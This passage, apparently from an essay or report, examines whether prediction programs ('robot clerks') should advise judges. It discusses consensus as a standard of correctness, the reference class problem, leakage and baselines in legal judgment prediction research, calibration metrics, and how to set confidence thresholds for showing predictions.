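| E | 42 | +18 | 36 | +12 |
| Average | 30 | +6 | 30 | +6 |

The gap between the harshest and the most lenient judge falls from 24 months to 12, so it matters much less which judge the offender gets. But the average sentence is still six months too long. Judge B, who had given the right sentence, now gives one that is three months too long.

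The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures the noise. It is 36 + 72 = 108 before the judges see the prediction and 36 + 18 = 54 afterwards. If every judge adopted the typical sentence, the noise would disappear and the error would fall to 36. The sentences would be closer to the right one overall, but every offender in this position would serve six months too many.

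When judges share a bias, following the prediction can make yes-or-no decisions worse. Suppose 100 people bring identical benefit appeals that should all succeed, but a shared bias gives each judge an 80% chance of refusing. Without a robot clerk, about 20 people still win because of the noise in judges' decisions. The robot clerk would predict a refusal with a confidence of 0.8, which is above a threshold of 0.75, and if every judge followed it, nobody would win. If the appeals should all fail, following the same prediction would prevent about 20 mistakes.

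A court can't tell from its own decisions which of the two situations it is in. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, face the same difficulty with child-abuse hotlines, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The usual model predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. They instead train their model on the call workers' decisions where the workers seem to agree, and on the later outcome elsewhere. They found that the workers recognised high-risk cases that the recorded outcome did not fully capture, which is a good reason to take agreement among experts seriously. But they call it a "crucial assumption" that agreement indicates correctness, because experts can also agree through shared mistakes or prejudices. They suggest comparing the predictions across demographic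 groups, which can raise suspicion but can't establish whether the experts are right.

### Defining the majority as right

Laqueur and Copus adopt the consensus standard, under which a decision is an error if most judges of the court would think it is, so they don't need an outside measure of the right decision. Copus also measures error by degrees. If 80% of panels would affirm a decision, affirming it has a 20% degree of error and reversing it has an 80% degree.

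If the correct decision is whatever most judges would decide, a bias that most judges share can't count as error. Condorcet's theorem gives the probability that a majority will find an answer that was already correct before anyone voted. Under this standard, the majority's view makes the answer correct, so a vote of the whole court is always right and there is no probability to calculate. The theorem can therefore help show that the typical decision is probably correct only if correctness is defined some other way, and it can't support the standard itself.

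Copus tested whether departures from the typical decision look like mistakes. In published Ninth Circuit opinions from 2011 and 2012, a panel's decision was more likely to draw a dissent when the model predicted that more panels would have gone the other way. When it predicted that more than 70% would have, the dissent rate was 29%. Such decisions also fared worse on further appeal, and later courts treated them more critically. This is good evidence that the model identifies decisions other judges would reject. But dissents, reversals and criticism all depend on judges disagreeing with each other, so they could not reveal an error that most judges share.

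Copus acknowledges that the method is much less appealing to anyone who doubts that a court's collective judgment is, on average, better than one panel's. Copus suggests that people tend to resist this idea because they picture themselves as the brave judge in the minority, though most people should usually worry more about an injustice that nobody notices. Copus also has two arguments that don't depend on the majority being right. A president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them, so their collective view has a legitimacy that a critic's view lacks. And people can plan around a consistent court even if its views are flawed.

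The argument from consistency seems the strongest of these for a robot clerk, because it holds even if we have no idea who is right. The consensus standard fits less well. Laqueur and Copus defend it for appeals, which already exist to let a larger group of judges correct a smaller one. They also accept that minority views of justice matter to the law's progress. A robot clerk would apply the majority's view before the first judge had decided anything, when a minority view might not yet have been heard.

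### The reference class problem

The argument so far assumes that the program can show the judge what most colleagues would do in this case. In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken, researchers in AI and law at Utrecht University, deny that it can. Their objection applies even to a program that performs well in tests.

Suppose that when a program predicts refusal, judges refuse 80% of the time. That figure describes all the cases in which the program predicts refusal, but the judge wants to know how likely it is that a rational colleague would refuse this appeal. The 80% figure doesn't logically imply an 80% chance in this case. Applying it here assumes that nothing else about the case is relevant. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right class of cases the reference class problem.

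Bex and Prakken give the example of a man called Giovanni. If 80% of people with Italian first names are Italian, and we know only his first name, it is reasonable to put the chance that he is Italian at 80%. If we then learn that his surname is Dutch, the 80% no longer applies to him. Similarly, a judge always knows more about a case than the program's prediction, because she has read the file and heard the parties. Bex and Prakken conclude that she can't treat the prediction as the normal decision, from which she should depart only in exceptional circumstances.

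A gambler betting on the result can make better use of the prediction than a judge, because he may know nothing else about the case. Bex and Prakken distinguish the gambler's interest in predictability from two things courts might mean by consistency: that different judges would decide the same case alike, and that similar cases get similar decisions. A court could guarantee the first by ordering every judge to follow the program. The program would then be 100% accurate, and people would come to regard its predictions as the law, whether or not anyone could justify them. But the order wouldn't guarantee that similar cases get similar decisions, because a program that works from the words of a case may miss a small difference in wording that matters a great deal in law.

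They also see no reason to assume in advance that judges without such a program are inconsistent. Copus and Hübert's estimate gives a reason to think so, at least for the Ninth Circuit, but it doesn't show that a prediction would help.

Bex and Prakken credit a challenge to their view to Giovanni Sartor, another scholar of AI and law. If research showed that judges make fewer mistakes by always following the program than by looking at all the particulars of each case, wouldn't it be more rational to follow it? They answer that it depends on what courts are for. A bank deciding on a loan wants to limit its losses over thousands of customers, so it can sensibly rely on statistics about similar applicants, but the applicant wants the bank to consider her own circumstances. If the aim of judging is to make as few errors as possible in the long run, they see no objection in principle to relying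 on a program that demonstrably reduces errors, but if the aim is to do justice in each individual case, they think the prediction is irrelevant. They leave the choice to legal policy, though they think most legal procedures are mainly designed for individual justice.

The two aims are closer together in a court than in the bank example. A bank can profit from a rule that treats some customers unfairly, but the only benefit a court gets from a low error rate is that fewer people suffer a wrong decision. Someone who didn't yet know which side of a case she would be on might well choose the procedure with fewer errors. She would give up having a judge consider her particular circumstances, which people may reasonably want even if it makes the result slightly less accurate. Current procedural rules usually entitle them to this, so a judge who always followed the program would very likely break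 those rules.

Bex and Prakken reply that nobody has explained how the judge should combine the prediction with everything else she knows, and that combining them carelessly could lose the reduction in errors that Sartor's argument relies on. They would prefer the program to give legal reasons, which the judge could assess on their merits while ignoring that a program had predicted the outcome.

As the objection shows, a judge can't simply adopt the 80% as her own estimate, but she can still learn something from the prediction. For example, someone named Giovanni with a Dutch surname is still more likely to be Italian than someone named Willem with the same surname.

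### Adding a fact the model did not see

Bayes' rule gives a method for combining the two. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = odds from the prediction × (how common the new fact is among successful appeals ÷ how common it is among failed ones)

Suppose the program gives a benefit appeal a 20% chance of success, which is odds of 1 to 4. At the hearing, the claimant produces a specialist's letter that the program had no information about. Among appeals that look the same to the program, suppose 60% of those that succeed involve a letter like this, compared with 10% of those that fail. The letter is six times as common among the successes, so it multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance of success. The judge should now expect a typical colleague to allow the appeal. The prediction still matters because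 it gives her the starting odds, which she needs to work out the new ones.

The calculation also shows how strong a new fact must be to make success more likely than failure. If the predicted chance of success is 20%, the fact must be more than four times as common among successful appeals as among unsuccessful ones. If the prediction is 10%, it must be more than nine times as common.

The method goes wrong if the program has already used the fact. Suppose the database has a column for specialists' letters, so the 20% already includes the effect of this one. Without the letter, the program would have given odds of 1 to 24, or a 4% chance. A judge who doesn't know this and multiplies by six again will get 60%, when the right figure is still 20%. If the letter instead mostly repeats a diagnosis that the program already had, it might be only one and a half times as common among the successes,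 and the chance of success would rise to 27%. The judge can't make these adjustments unless she knows which facts the program used.

She can make the same mistake without any new fact. Suppose she reads the file, thinks the appeal has an 80% chance of failing, and then sees that the program's prediction is also 80%. If she treats the two as independent evidence, she will multiply odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and become 94% sure. But both estimates are based mostly on the same facts, so their agreement should make her only a little more confident.

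Even a careful judge usually has to guess how often a new fact turns up in successful and failed appeals, because nobody has counted. The bail study suggests that judges may guess too high. If a claimant's confident manner at the hearing is just as common in failed appeals as in successful ones, the chance of success stays at 20%, however persuasive the judge found it.

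## How accurately court decisions can be predicted, and what even odds mean

Research on predicting court decisions from text grew rapidly after 2016, when Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that a program could predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. The court decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers had picked equal numbers of cases with and without a violation, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

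Ash relied on four similar accuracy figures: 67% for American bankruptcy courts, 70% for the US Supreme Court, 82% for asylum courts and 88% for charging decisions. They are weaker evidence for a robot clerk than they seem. The highest figure is for decisions by prosecutors, not judges. The bankruptcy study, according to its title, used judges' writing style, which a model of the typical judge has to leave out. Ash also doesn't report, for any of the four, how often always guessing the most common outcome would be right.

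### Text written after the decision

Researchers can rarely get the papers a court saw before it decided, so they usually work from the published judgment, which the judge writes after reaching a decision. A judgment that says the claimant "failed to establish" something reveals the outcome, and even a neutral-looking statement of facts may omit whatever turned out not to matter. Researchers call this leakage. Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, point out that courts often don't finalise these statements of facts until they know the outcome. They therefore describe the usual task as retrospective classification rather than prediction.

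Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride made this criticism of the whole field in *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023). They surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% really predicted court decisions. Medvedeva and other colleagues had already tried to fix the problem by training a model on documents written before the European court's judgments, and performance fell. Removing the leakage could explain the drop, but the earlier documents may also have lacked information that the court properly relied on.

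*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage in 33,158 UK Employment Tribunal claims. The models predicted whether each claim would win, lose or end in some other way, using a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome. The researchers then had a language model check the 5,000 three-word phrases used by their best simple model, and it flagged 200 that might give the outcome away, such as "claimant failed to".

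The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives each outcome equal weight, however rare it is.

| What the predictor used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| All phrases in training, but no flagged ones in the test | 60.9 |
| No flagged phrases in training | 61.6 |
| Law PhD students reading the same summaries | About 51 |

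A model given only the 200 flagged phrases predicted better than employment law specialists. But removing those phrases before training lowered the score by less than one point, so Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use judgments if they check them for leakage.

This seems a little optimistic. When a law professor reviewed a sample of the phrases, the professor agreed with the language model only 53% of the time about which ones revealed the outcome, so the model may well have missed some that did. It probably also flagged some that didn't, such as "Unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a type of claim. And deleting phrases can't restore facts that the judge left out.

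A robot clerk has to predict the decision before the judgment exists, so if leakage raised a model's score, the model will do worse in a real court than in the test.

### What a constant guess would get

The US Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear, and mostly picks ones in which the justices suspect the lower court was wrong. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) used 56 cases from the Court's 2024 term as a test. The Court reversed the lower court in 41 of them, so always guessing "reverse" would have been right 73% of the time.

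Stiglitz ran an updated version of the model behind Ash's 70% figure on the same term, and it scored 75%. When restricted to information available at the time of oral argument, it scored 73%, no better than the constant guess.

Stiglitz's own model, a language model further trained on briefs, lower-court decisions and oral arguments from 2010 onwards, did better. It predicted 82% of the cases correctly, compared with 76% for a crowd of human forecasters. But 82% is 46 of the 56 cases, only five more than guessing the same outcome every time would get right, and the model correctly predicted just 7 of the 15 cases in which the court affirmed.

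It also learned the habits of nine particular justices, and it used the questions they asked at oral argument, which improved its accuracy substantially. A robot clerk wouldn't have either advantage, because it would leave out the judge's identity and make its prediction before the hearing.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the following term. They found that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of the accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from the court's ordinary ideological line-up, not from anything specific to the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds.

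### Cases the model has already read

A general-purpose language model may have been trained on the decision it is supposed to predict, or on later commentary about it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) shows how much case law current models have memorized. Given only the citation of an earlier case and five statements about what it decided, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the correct statement 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

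A model may remember a case without relying on that memory. When the researchers gave models the full passage with fictitious case names and citations, the models built for making decisions lost only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found no sign that models were more accurate on court decisions they could have seen in training. But only two of the models it tested had published training cut-off dates early enough for all the 2025 decisions to be new to them, and the paper doesn't rule out memorisation.

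A safer test uses cases that courts decide after the model's training has ended. Stillwell and Harrington could run such a test because all four of their models came out before the court's term began.

### Four ways to score a prediction

Suppose a program gives four benefit appeals a 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 chance of success, and the appeals with 0.9 and 0.4 succeed.

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the outcome with the higher predicted probability happened. The program was right about the appeals it gave 0.9 and 0.2, so its accuracy is 50%.

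*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. There are four ways to pair a success with a failure here, and the program ordered three of the pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Copus's model of the Ninth Circuit had an AUROC of about 0.70. Always guessing the more common outcome doesn't improve AUROC, but AUROC ignores the size of the probabilities, so it would be the same if the program had halved all four probabilities.

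The *Brier score* does take their size into account. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and averages the squared gap between the prediction and the result:

(0.1² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0.2²) ÷ 4 = 0.19

Lower is better, and a program that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

*Expected calibration error* measures how far the probabilities are from the actual success rates. It needs more cases because each success rate comes from a group of cases. Suppose a program gives 60 appeals a probability of 0.8 and 45 of them (75%) succeed, a gap of 0.05. It gives another 40 appeals a probability of 0.3 and 20 of them (50%) succeed, a gap of 0.20. Weighting each gap by its share of the appeals gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, so the program's probabilities are off by 11 percentage points on average.

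A robot clerk needs both a low calibration error and a good AUROC.

Stiglitz reports a calibration error of 0.058 for individual justices' votes, which is good, and a Brier score of 0.17. Stiglitz compares that score with the 0.35 a program would get by always predicting a reversal vote with certainty. A fairer comparison is with a program that always predicts a 65% chance of a reversal vote, the actual share of votes to reverse, which would score 0.23. There were too few whole cases to fill the usual ten groups. With three groups, the calibration error for cases was 0.09.

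### A thousand human rights cases

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, studied 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court had found at least one violation in 89.8% of them, so guessing "violation" every time would have been right about nine times in ten. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company, and so might have a reason to present such tools favourably, but the main results on prediction are unflattering to them.

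Saka gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 of the cases, half of them violations, and asked for the probability of a violation. Opus had an AUROC of 0.83 and GPT-5.5 had 0.85. A much simpler model that uses only the frequency of words and word pairs had 0.84. With 200 cases, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The language models' probabilities were not very reliable either. The calibration error was 0.158 for Opus and 0.205 for GPT-5.5. Their Brier scores were 0.197 and 0.207, so they did only moderately better than answering 0.5 every time.

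The comparison isn't entirely fair to the language models, because Saka trained the word-frequency model on 9,000 of the court's earlier cases. But Saka accepts that the language models may have seen the court's case law in training, which would inflate their scores. All the models also worked from statements of facts that the court had written itself, which risks leakage. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. *Commit or Abstain?* tested later models, but they had to identify what earlier cases had decided, which is weak evidence of whether they could predict new decisions.

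A good AUROC doesn't guarantee useful probabilities. On all 1,000 cases, the word-frequency model had an AUROC of 0.834 and a Brier score of 0.111. A program that ignored the facts and gave every case a probability of 0.898 would have had a better Brier score, 0.092.

Testing on equal numbers of violations and non-violations also changes what even odds mean. The full set of 1,000 cases has 8.8 violations for every non-violation. If a model is well calibrated on the balanced sample and gives a case a probability of 0.5, a case like that in the full set would have odds of 8.8 to 1, or a 90% chance of being a violation. A case with 0.7 in the sample would have a 95% chance. The calibration errors of Opus and GPT-5.5 therefore don't show how well calibrated they would be on the court's real caseload, and a threshold that suits the sample could be quite wrong for the court.

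Mixing up the two rates can make the predicted probabilities much less accurate. One of Saka's methods had the language models score each paragraph of the facts separately, and combined the scores using the 89.8% rate, even though only half of the sample were violations. The calibration error rose to about 0.46. In one case, the court found a violation after national courts had rejected a man's paternity claim as out of time. Opus's scores for the nine paragraphs averaged 0.79. Part of the combining method treated each paragraph as independent evidence and counted any score below 0.898 as evidence against a violation, so it turned those scores into a probability of 0.12.

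### Predictions made while the case is still open

The largest test that avoids most of these problems is *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 102,721 civil court cases from 12 US states. After each filing, a model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on record at that point. The researchers trained the model on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

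The model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing a settlement. It gave a win or a loss a probability above 90% for only about one document in twenty, and in those cases it was right 95% to 97% of the time.

That counts against using a robot clerk to save time on clear-cut cases, which Ash thought were probably the majority. Lera and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound, because a case may be clear to a judge who has information that the model lacks. Predicting settlements also makes their task harder than a robot clerk's, since settlements depend on what the parties do and a judge only needs predictions for cases that reach a decision. Even so, a court shouldn't assume that cases that are easy for judges will be easy for the program.

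Cases in state courts were more predictable than those in federal courts. Claims over injuries and other civil wrongs were the most predictable type of case, and business, intellectual property and property disputes were the least predictable.

### Three causes of a prediction near 0.5

Ash's rule treats all predictions near 0.5 alike, but they can have quite different causes.

A prediction of 0.5 may mean that judges really disagree, in which case it is correct and more data won't change it. It may also mean that the record lacks the deciding fact, such as a prisoner's manner at a parole hearing. A judge who can observe that fact may find the case easy.

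The training data may also contain too few similar cases. If 10 out of 20 similar appeals succeeded, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. If 500 out of 1,000 succeeded, it is probably between 47% and 53%. The program would show 0.5 either way.

We can't tell from the probability alone whether it reflects the ambiguity of the case or the model's lack of knowledge. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual measures of a model's uncertainty combine the two. We can use them to measure one only if we already know that the other is small.

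Xu and colleagues compared models' confidence with real disagreement between judges, using votes from about 11,000 European Court of Human Rights cases. The judges voted 17,604 times on whether a state had violated a particular article of the convention, and only about 7% of those votes were split. In the court's seven-judge chambers, around 60% of the split votes had a single dissenter. The models' confidence was a reasonable guide to whether their predictions were right, but a poorer guide to how the judges divided.

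This suggests that when a model is unsure about a human rights case, it is usually not because the judges were divided. But the votes may hide some disagreement, because the judges discuss a case before they vote and some may give way to the majority.

Judges can also split in a way that is easy to predict. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted eight of the nine cases that the Supreme Court decided by 6 votes to 3, but only six of the ten that it decided by 7 to 2. Stiglitz's explanation is that many of the 6–3 cases followed familiar ideological lines. Because the same nine justices normally hear every case, a model can give one side a near-certain chance of winning even when it predicts three dissents. If one of the nine, chosen at random, heard the case alone, that side's chance of winning would be 0.67. A robot clerk for judges who sit alone would therefore give much less confident predictions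 than one for the full court, even though the judges and their views are the same.

A court can check whether an even-odds prediction comes from disagreement among judges by asking several of them to decide the same file independently, though that takes up the time the program was meant to save.

To check for missing facts, researchers can give the model more information and see whether it helps. Lera and colleagues compared a basic model with one that also had the text of the filings, similar past cases, and the records of the judges and law firms. For the most predictable documents, the models' predictions rarely differed, and when they did, the fuller model was right 90% of the time. For the least predictable, the predictions differed 45% of the time, and the two models were right about equally often. Predictions also didn't become more certain as a case went on, once the researchers accounted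 for harder cases lasting longer. Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the hard cases stayed hard to predict because the law left the result open or because the deciding information never reached the record.

Developers can check whether the model has seen too few similar cases by training it several times on different samples of past cases. If its predictions for an appeal vary widely, it has seen too few. Santosh and colleagues used a version of this idea that takes less computing, called Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction many times while randomly switching off parts of the model. It gave better estimates of confidence than the model's ordinary probability did.

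When the model predicts even odds, the judge decides alone whatever the cause, but a court might respond differently to each cause. It can start recording a fact that the data lack, or wait for more decisions on a rare type of case. Neither will help if its judges disagree about the law. In that case, an appeal that settles the question would do more good than a better model.

### Why an unfamiliar case can look certain

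When a model has little information about a case, its prediction tends toward the court's usual outcome, not 0.5. New kinds of case therefore don't always fall in the uncertain band, where the judge would decide alone. Stiglitz found that the model correctly predicted only one of the Supreme Court's six unanimous decisions to affirm, probably because it picked up a weak signal and defaulted to "reverse". If a court finds a violation in 90% of its cases, a model with no useful information about a new case might give a violation a probability of 0.9, well above a threshold of 0.75.

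A new case may also match the old ones in every respect the database records. Suppose a tribunal has refused 90% of appeals from people who missed a medical assessment, and a new regulation then excuses anyone who was in hospital at the time. The database doesn't record who was in hospital and contains no decisions made under the regulation, so the program will still predict refusal with a confidence of 0.9.

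Something similar may have happened in Thompson v. United States, a case about a conviction for making false statements to a federal agency. Stiglitz's model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they are usually sceptical of criminal defendants. But the law covered only false statements, not misleading ones, and both justices voted to reverse.

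Stiglitz compares the problem to a weighted coin. We may estimate that it lands heads 99% of the time, but how much we should rely on that estimate depends on how sure we are of it. We should rely on it much less if the true figure could reasonably be 1%.

Good calibration doesn't rule this out, because calibration is an average. Suppose a program gives each of 1,000 appeals a 0.9 chance of success, and 900 succeed. Twenty of the appeals depend on a new rule, and only four of those succeed. The other 980 succeed 91% of the time, so the program still looks perfectly calibrated overall. A more powerful model won't necessarily avoid the problem. Santosh and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident, although the models they tested were small by current standards.

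A threshold on confidence will therefore miss some of the cases that most need a judge's full attention. One safeguard is to check separately how similar the new case is to past ones. Lera and colleagues' model already finds the most similar earlier cases and records how close they are, so a robot clerk could withhold its prediction when nothing in the database is close enough. That would catch many cases with unusual facts, but not the hospital appeals, which resemble past cases in the database. Somebody at the tribunal would have to notice the new regulation and switch off the predictions for appeals about missed assessments until judges had decided enough of them under the new rule.

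## Choosing the threshold from errors, time and disagreement

Ash gave no threshold beyond "near 50/50", and the 0.75 in the benefit-appeal example was only an illustration. In 1970, C. K. Chow, who worked on pattern recognition at IBM, gave engineers a formula for a related problem, which was when a machine should act on its own guess and when it should pass the case to a person. A court can't use the formula as it stands, because a robot clerk never acts by itself, but it is the natural place to start.

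### When a program decides by itself

Suppose a program can either decide a case or send it to a person for review. A review costs r, a wrong decision costs c, and a right decision costs nothing. If the program is right with probability q, deciding the case costs (1 − q)·c on average. The program should therefore decide when

(1 − q)·c ≤ r, or 1 − q ≤ r/c

The system should act without a review when its chance of error is at most the burden of a review divided by the harm of an error. If an error is 10 times as bad as a review, a 10% chance of error is acceptable and the confidence threshold is 0.9. Chow showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) that a rule of this kind gives the best available trade-off between errors and reviews.

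The threshold depends only on how many reviews a court would carry out to prevent one wrong decision, so the court doesn't have to put a price on one. If it would carry out 100, the threshold is 0.99. If it would carry out two or fewer, the program never sends a case for review, because its confidence is never below 0.5 when there are only two possible outcomes.

Chow's rule only requires the model to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since the program acts either way. But Chow assumed that the probabilities were exactly right. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) found that a single threshold no longer gives the best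 trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. They got better results on remote-sensing images by using a different threshold for each category.

Developers still use Chow's rule. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of language models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and suggests that an application act on the confident answers and pass the rest to a person. On a sample of benchmark questions, the largest model had a confidence above 0.9 for 58% of its answers, and 97.3% of those were right. Court cases look much harder to predict with confidence, since Lera and colleagues' model reached that confidence in a win or a loss for only about one document in twenty. A threshold of 0.9 can therefore cover most of one set of cases or questions and very little of another.

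Chow's rule also misses unfamiliar cases where the model's confidence is wrongly high. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats unfamiliarity as a separate reason to abstain. In one design it describes, a filter compares each new case with the training data before the predictor runs. A court that used this filter with Chow's rule would apply the threshold only to cases that had passed the filter.

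### Two kinds of mistake

So far both mistakes have had the same cost. In the benefit appeals, though, wrongly refusing someone may leave them unable to pay the rent, while wrongly allowing an appeal costs public money. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 20, a wrongful success costs 5 and a review costs 1. Let p be the predicted probability that the appeal succeeds. A program deciding by itself should allow the appeal when

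(1 − p)·5 ≤ 1, so p ≥ 0.8

and refuse it when

p·20 ≤ 1, so p ≤ 0.05

The confidence threshold is now 0.8 for a success and 0.95 for a refusal. The uncertain band therefore runs from a 0.05 to a 0.8 probability of success, extending further below 0.5 than above it.

Of the hundred appeals in the earlier example, these thresholds cover only the 30 with a 0.90 chance of success. Judges would decide the 40 with a 0.20 chance without a prediction, although a single threshold of 0.75 would have covered them. The program would then predict only success. Copus's Ninth Circuit model had the opposite problem, because at a threshold of 0.75 it could only predict that the judges would affirm. If judges follow the predictions, more appeals will probably succeed. A tribunal that really thinks wrongful refusals are four times as bad may be happy with that, but it should know that weighting the errors this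 way has this effect.

Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, works out the general version and the condition for having an uncertain band. If the two errors carry losses a and b, the loss from a review must be less than ab/(a + b), which is 100/25 = 4 here. When it reaches 4, the two thresholds meet at p = 0.2. At 4 or above, the program does best to decide every appeal itself, allowing any with at least a 20% chance of success. The threshold is this low because a wrongful refusal is treated as four times as bad as a wrongful success.

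Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, warns that these costs are hard to choose because they depend on knowledge of the field and on people's preferences, and that a poor choice distorts the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids having to choose them by limiting how often the program may abstain and then searching for the two thresholds that work best within those limits. A tribunal might find this easier, since it probably has a better idea of how many appeals its judges can handle unaided than of what a wrongful refusal costs. But it would still be accepting some wrongful refusals, and the judges' workload would determine how many.

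Another reason to have two thresholds is that one outcome may be much rarer than the other. Saka tuned a program to decide the easy human rights cases on its own, with a separate threshold for each outcome because only about one case in ten ended without a violation. A single threshold could look accurate overall while doing badly on those cases.

### From deciding to advising

Chow's rule has a cost for a review but none for the reviewer's own mistakes. Judges make them too. If an unaided judge is right with probability h, sending her the case costs r + (1 − h)·c, and the program should act when

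q ≥ h − r/c

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive the same condition for a person who either accepts a recommendation or works out the answer alone. They assume an idealised person who takes the program's confidence at face value and accepts the recommendation whenever accepting has the higher expected payoff.

A judge may reject a prediction that she ought to accept, or accept one that she ought to reject. The simplest way to allow for this is to let w be the chance that she adopts the prediction when she sees it. Let t be the value of the time that she saves because the court shows it. With the prediction, she is right with probability wq + (1 − w)h instead of h, so showing it produces a gain of

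t + wc(q − h)

which is positive when

q > h − t/(wc)

This model is simple, but it shows which facts a court would need. Suppose unaided judges are right 85% of the time and adopt half the predictions they see. If the time saved on each case is worth 1 and the harm from an error is 20, the threshold is 0.85 − 1/(0.5 × 20) = 0.75. If the prediction saves no time, the threshold is 0.85, and the court should show only predictions that are more likely to be right than the judge is. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the "switch-point" is the confidence at which a person and a program are equally accurate. Below it, people do better to keep their own decision.

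With the lower threshold, the court trades accuracy for time. In 100 cases where the prediction has exactly a 75% chance of being right, the judges adopt it in 50. Their accuracy in those 50 falls from 85% to 75%, so they make five more wrong decisions. Counting each error as 20, the five errors total 100, which equals the value of the time saved on all 100 cases. The people who lose those five cases might reasonably object that they suffer the errors so that the court can save time. A court that agrees with them should set t to zero and use a threshold of 0.85.

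The formula has an odd feature. The less often judges follow the predictions, the lower the threshold: if they adopt only a quarter of them, it drops to 0.65. This happens because the model credits the court with saving time even when the judge rejects the prediction. That might be true if the prediction helps her to find the important issue quickly. It is false if she has to stop and work out why she disagrees with it. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold depends on the assumption about time as follows:

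| Effect on the judge's time | Threshold |
|---|---|
| She saves time worth 1 whenever she sees a prediction | 0.75 |
| She saves it only when she adopts the prediction | 0.80 |
| She saves it when she adopts, and loses as much when she rejects | 0.85 |
| She saves no time | 0.85 |

Bansal and colleagues derive the rule in the second row. It doesn't depend on the share of predictions that judges adopt, because a prediction brings benefits or harms only when the judge adopts it. Determining which row applies to a court requires timing its judges.

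Bansal and colleagues also noticed that if people ignore predictions below the threshold, the program's accuracy on those cases is irrelevant. A model that is less accurate overall could therefore be more useful, provided that it is right more often, or confident more often, where people rely on it. They trained models to maximise the joint payoff of person and program, and tested them on six datasets, including records of loans, reoffending and hospital deaths. The expected payoff, calculated from the models' own probabilities, rose on five of the six. The payoff from actual outcomes rose on only one dataset with a simple type of model and on two with a more complex one. The idea seems sound, but these results don't yet justify choosing a less accurate model.

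Using a single value of h is another simplification, since judges find some cases harder than others. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested interfaces that estimate whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right on each task, and adjust the advice accordingly. These worked better when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. When the AI was unsure and wrong, one of the interfaces clearly worked better than just displaying the AI's confidence. The benefit is less dependable in the dangerous cases, where the AI is confident and wrong.

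The formula also requires q and h to use the same standard of what is right, and a robot clerk's confidence doesn't automatically meet that requirement. Even a well-calibrated confidence is the chance that the prediction is right only if "right" means what a typical colleague would decide. Under that standard, h can't be a fixed 0.85. The choice of standard matters a great deal in close cases.

### Which predictions the judge follows

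The rule for advice assumes that the judge's chance of adopting a prediction doesn't depend on whether her own view was already right. Small departures from this assumption can change the result more than the weight given to errors, time or disagreement does.

In another 100 cases, h = 0.85 and q = 0.75. The judge, deciding alone, and the program are both right in 65 cases and both wrong in 5. Only the judge is right in 20, and only the program is right in 10. The prediction can make a difference only in the 30 cases where they disagree.

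| Adopts when she was right | Adopts when she was wrong | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80 |
| 20% | 80% | 89 |
| 80% | 20% | 71 |

In the first row the judge loses 10 right decisions and gains 5, as the formula implies. In the second she can mostly tell when to follow the program, and she ends up more accurate than she would be alone, even though the program is less accurate than she is. In the third the results would be very bad, and no threshold near 0.75 would be safe.

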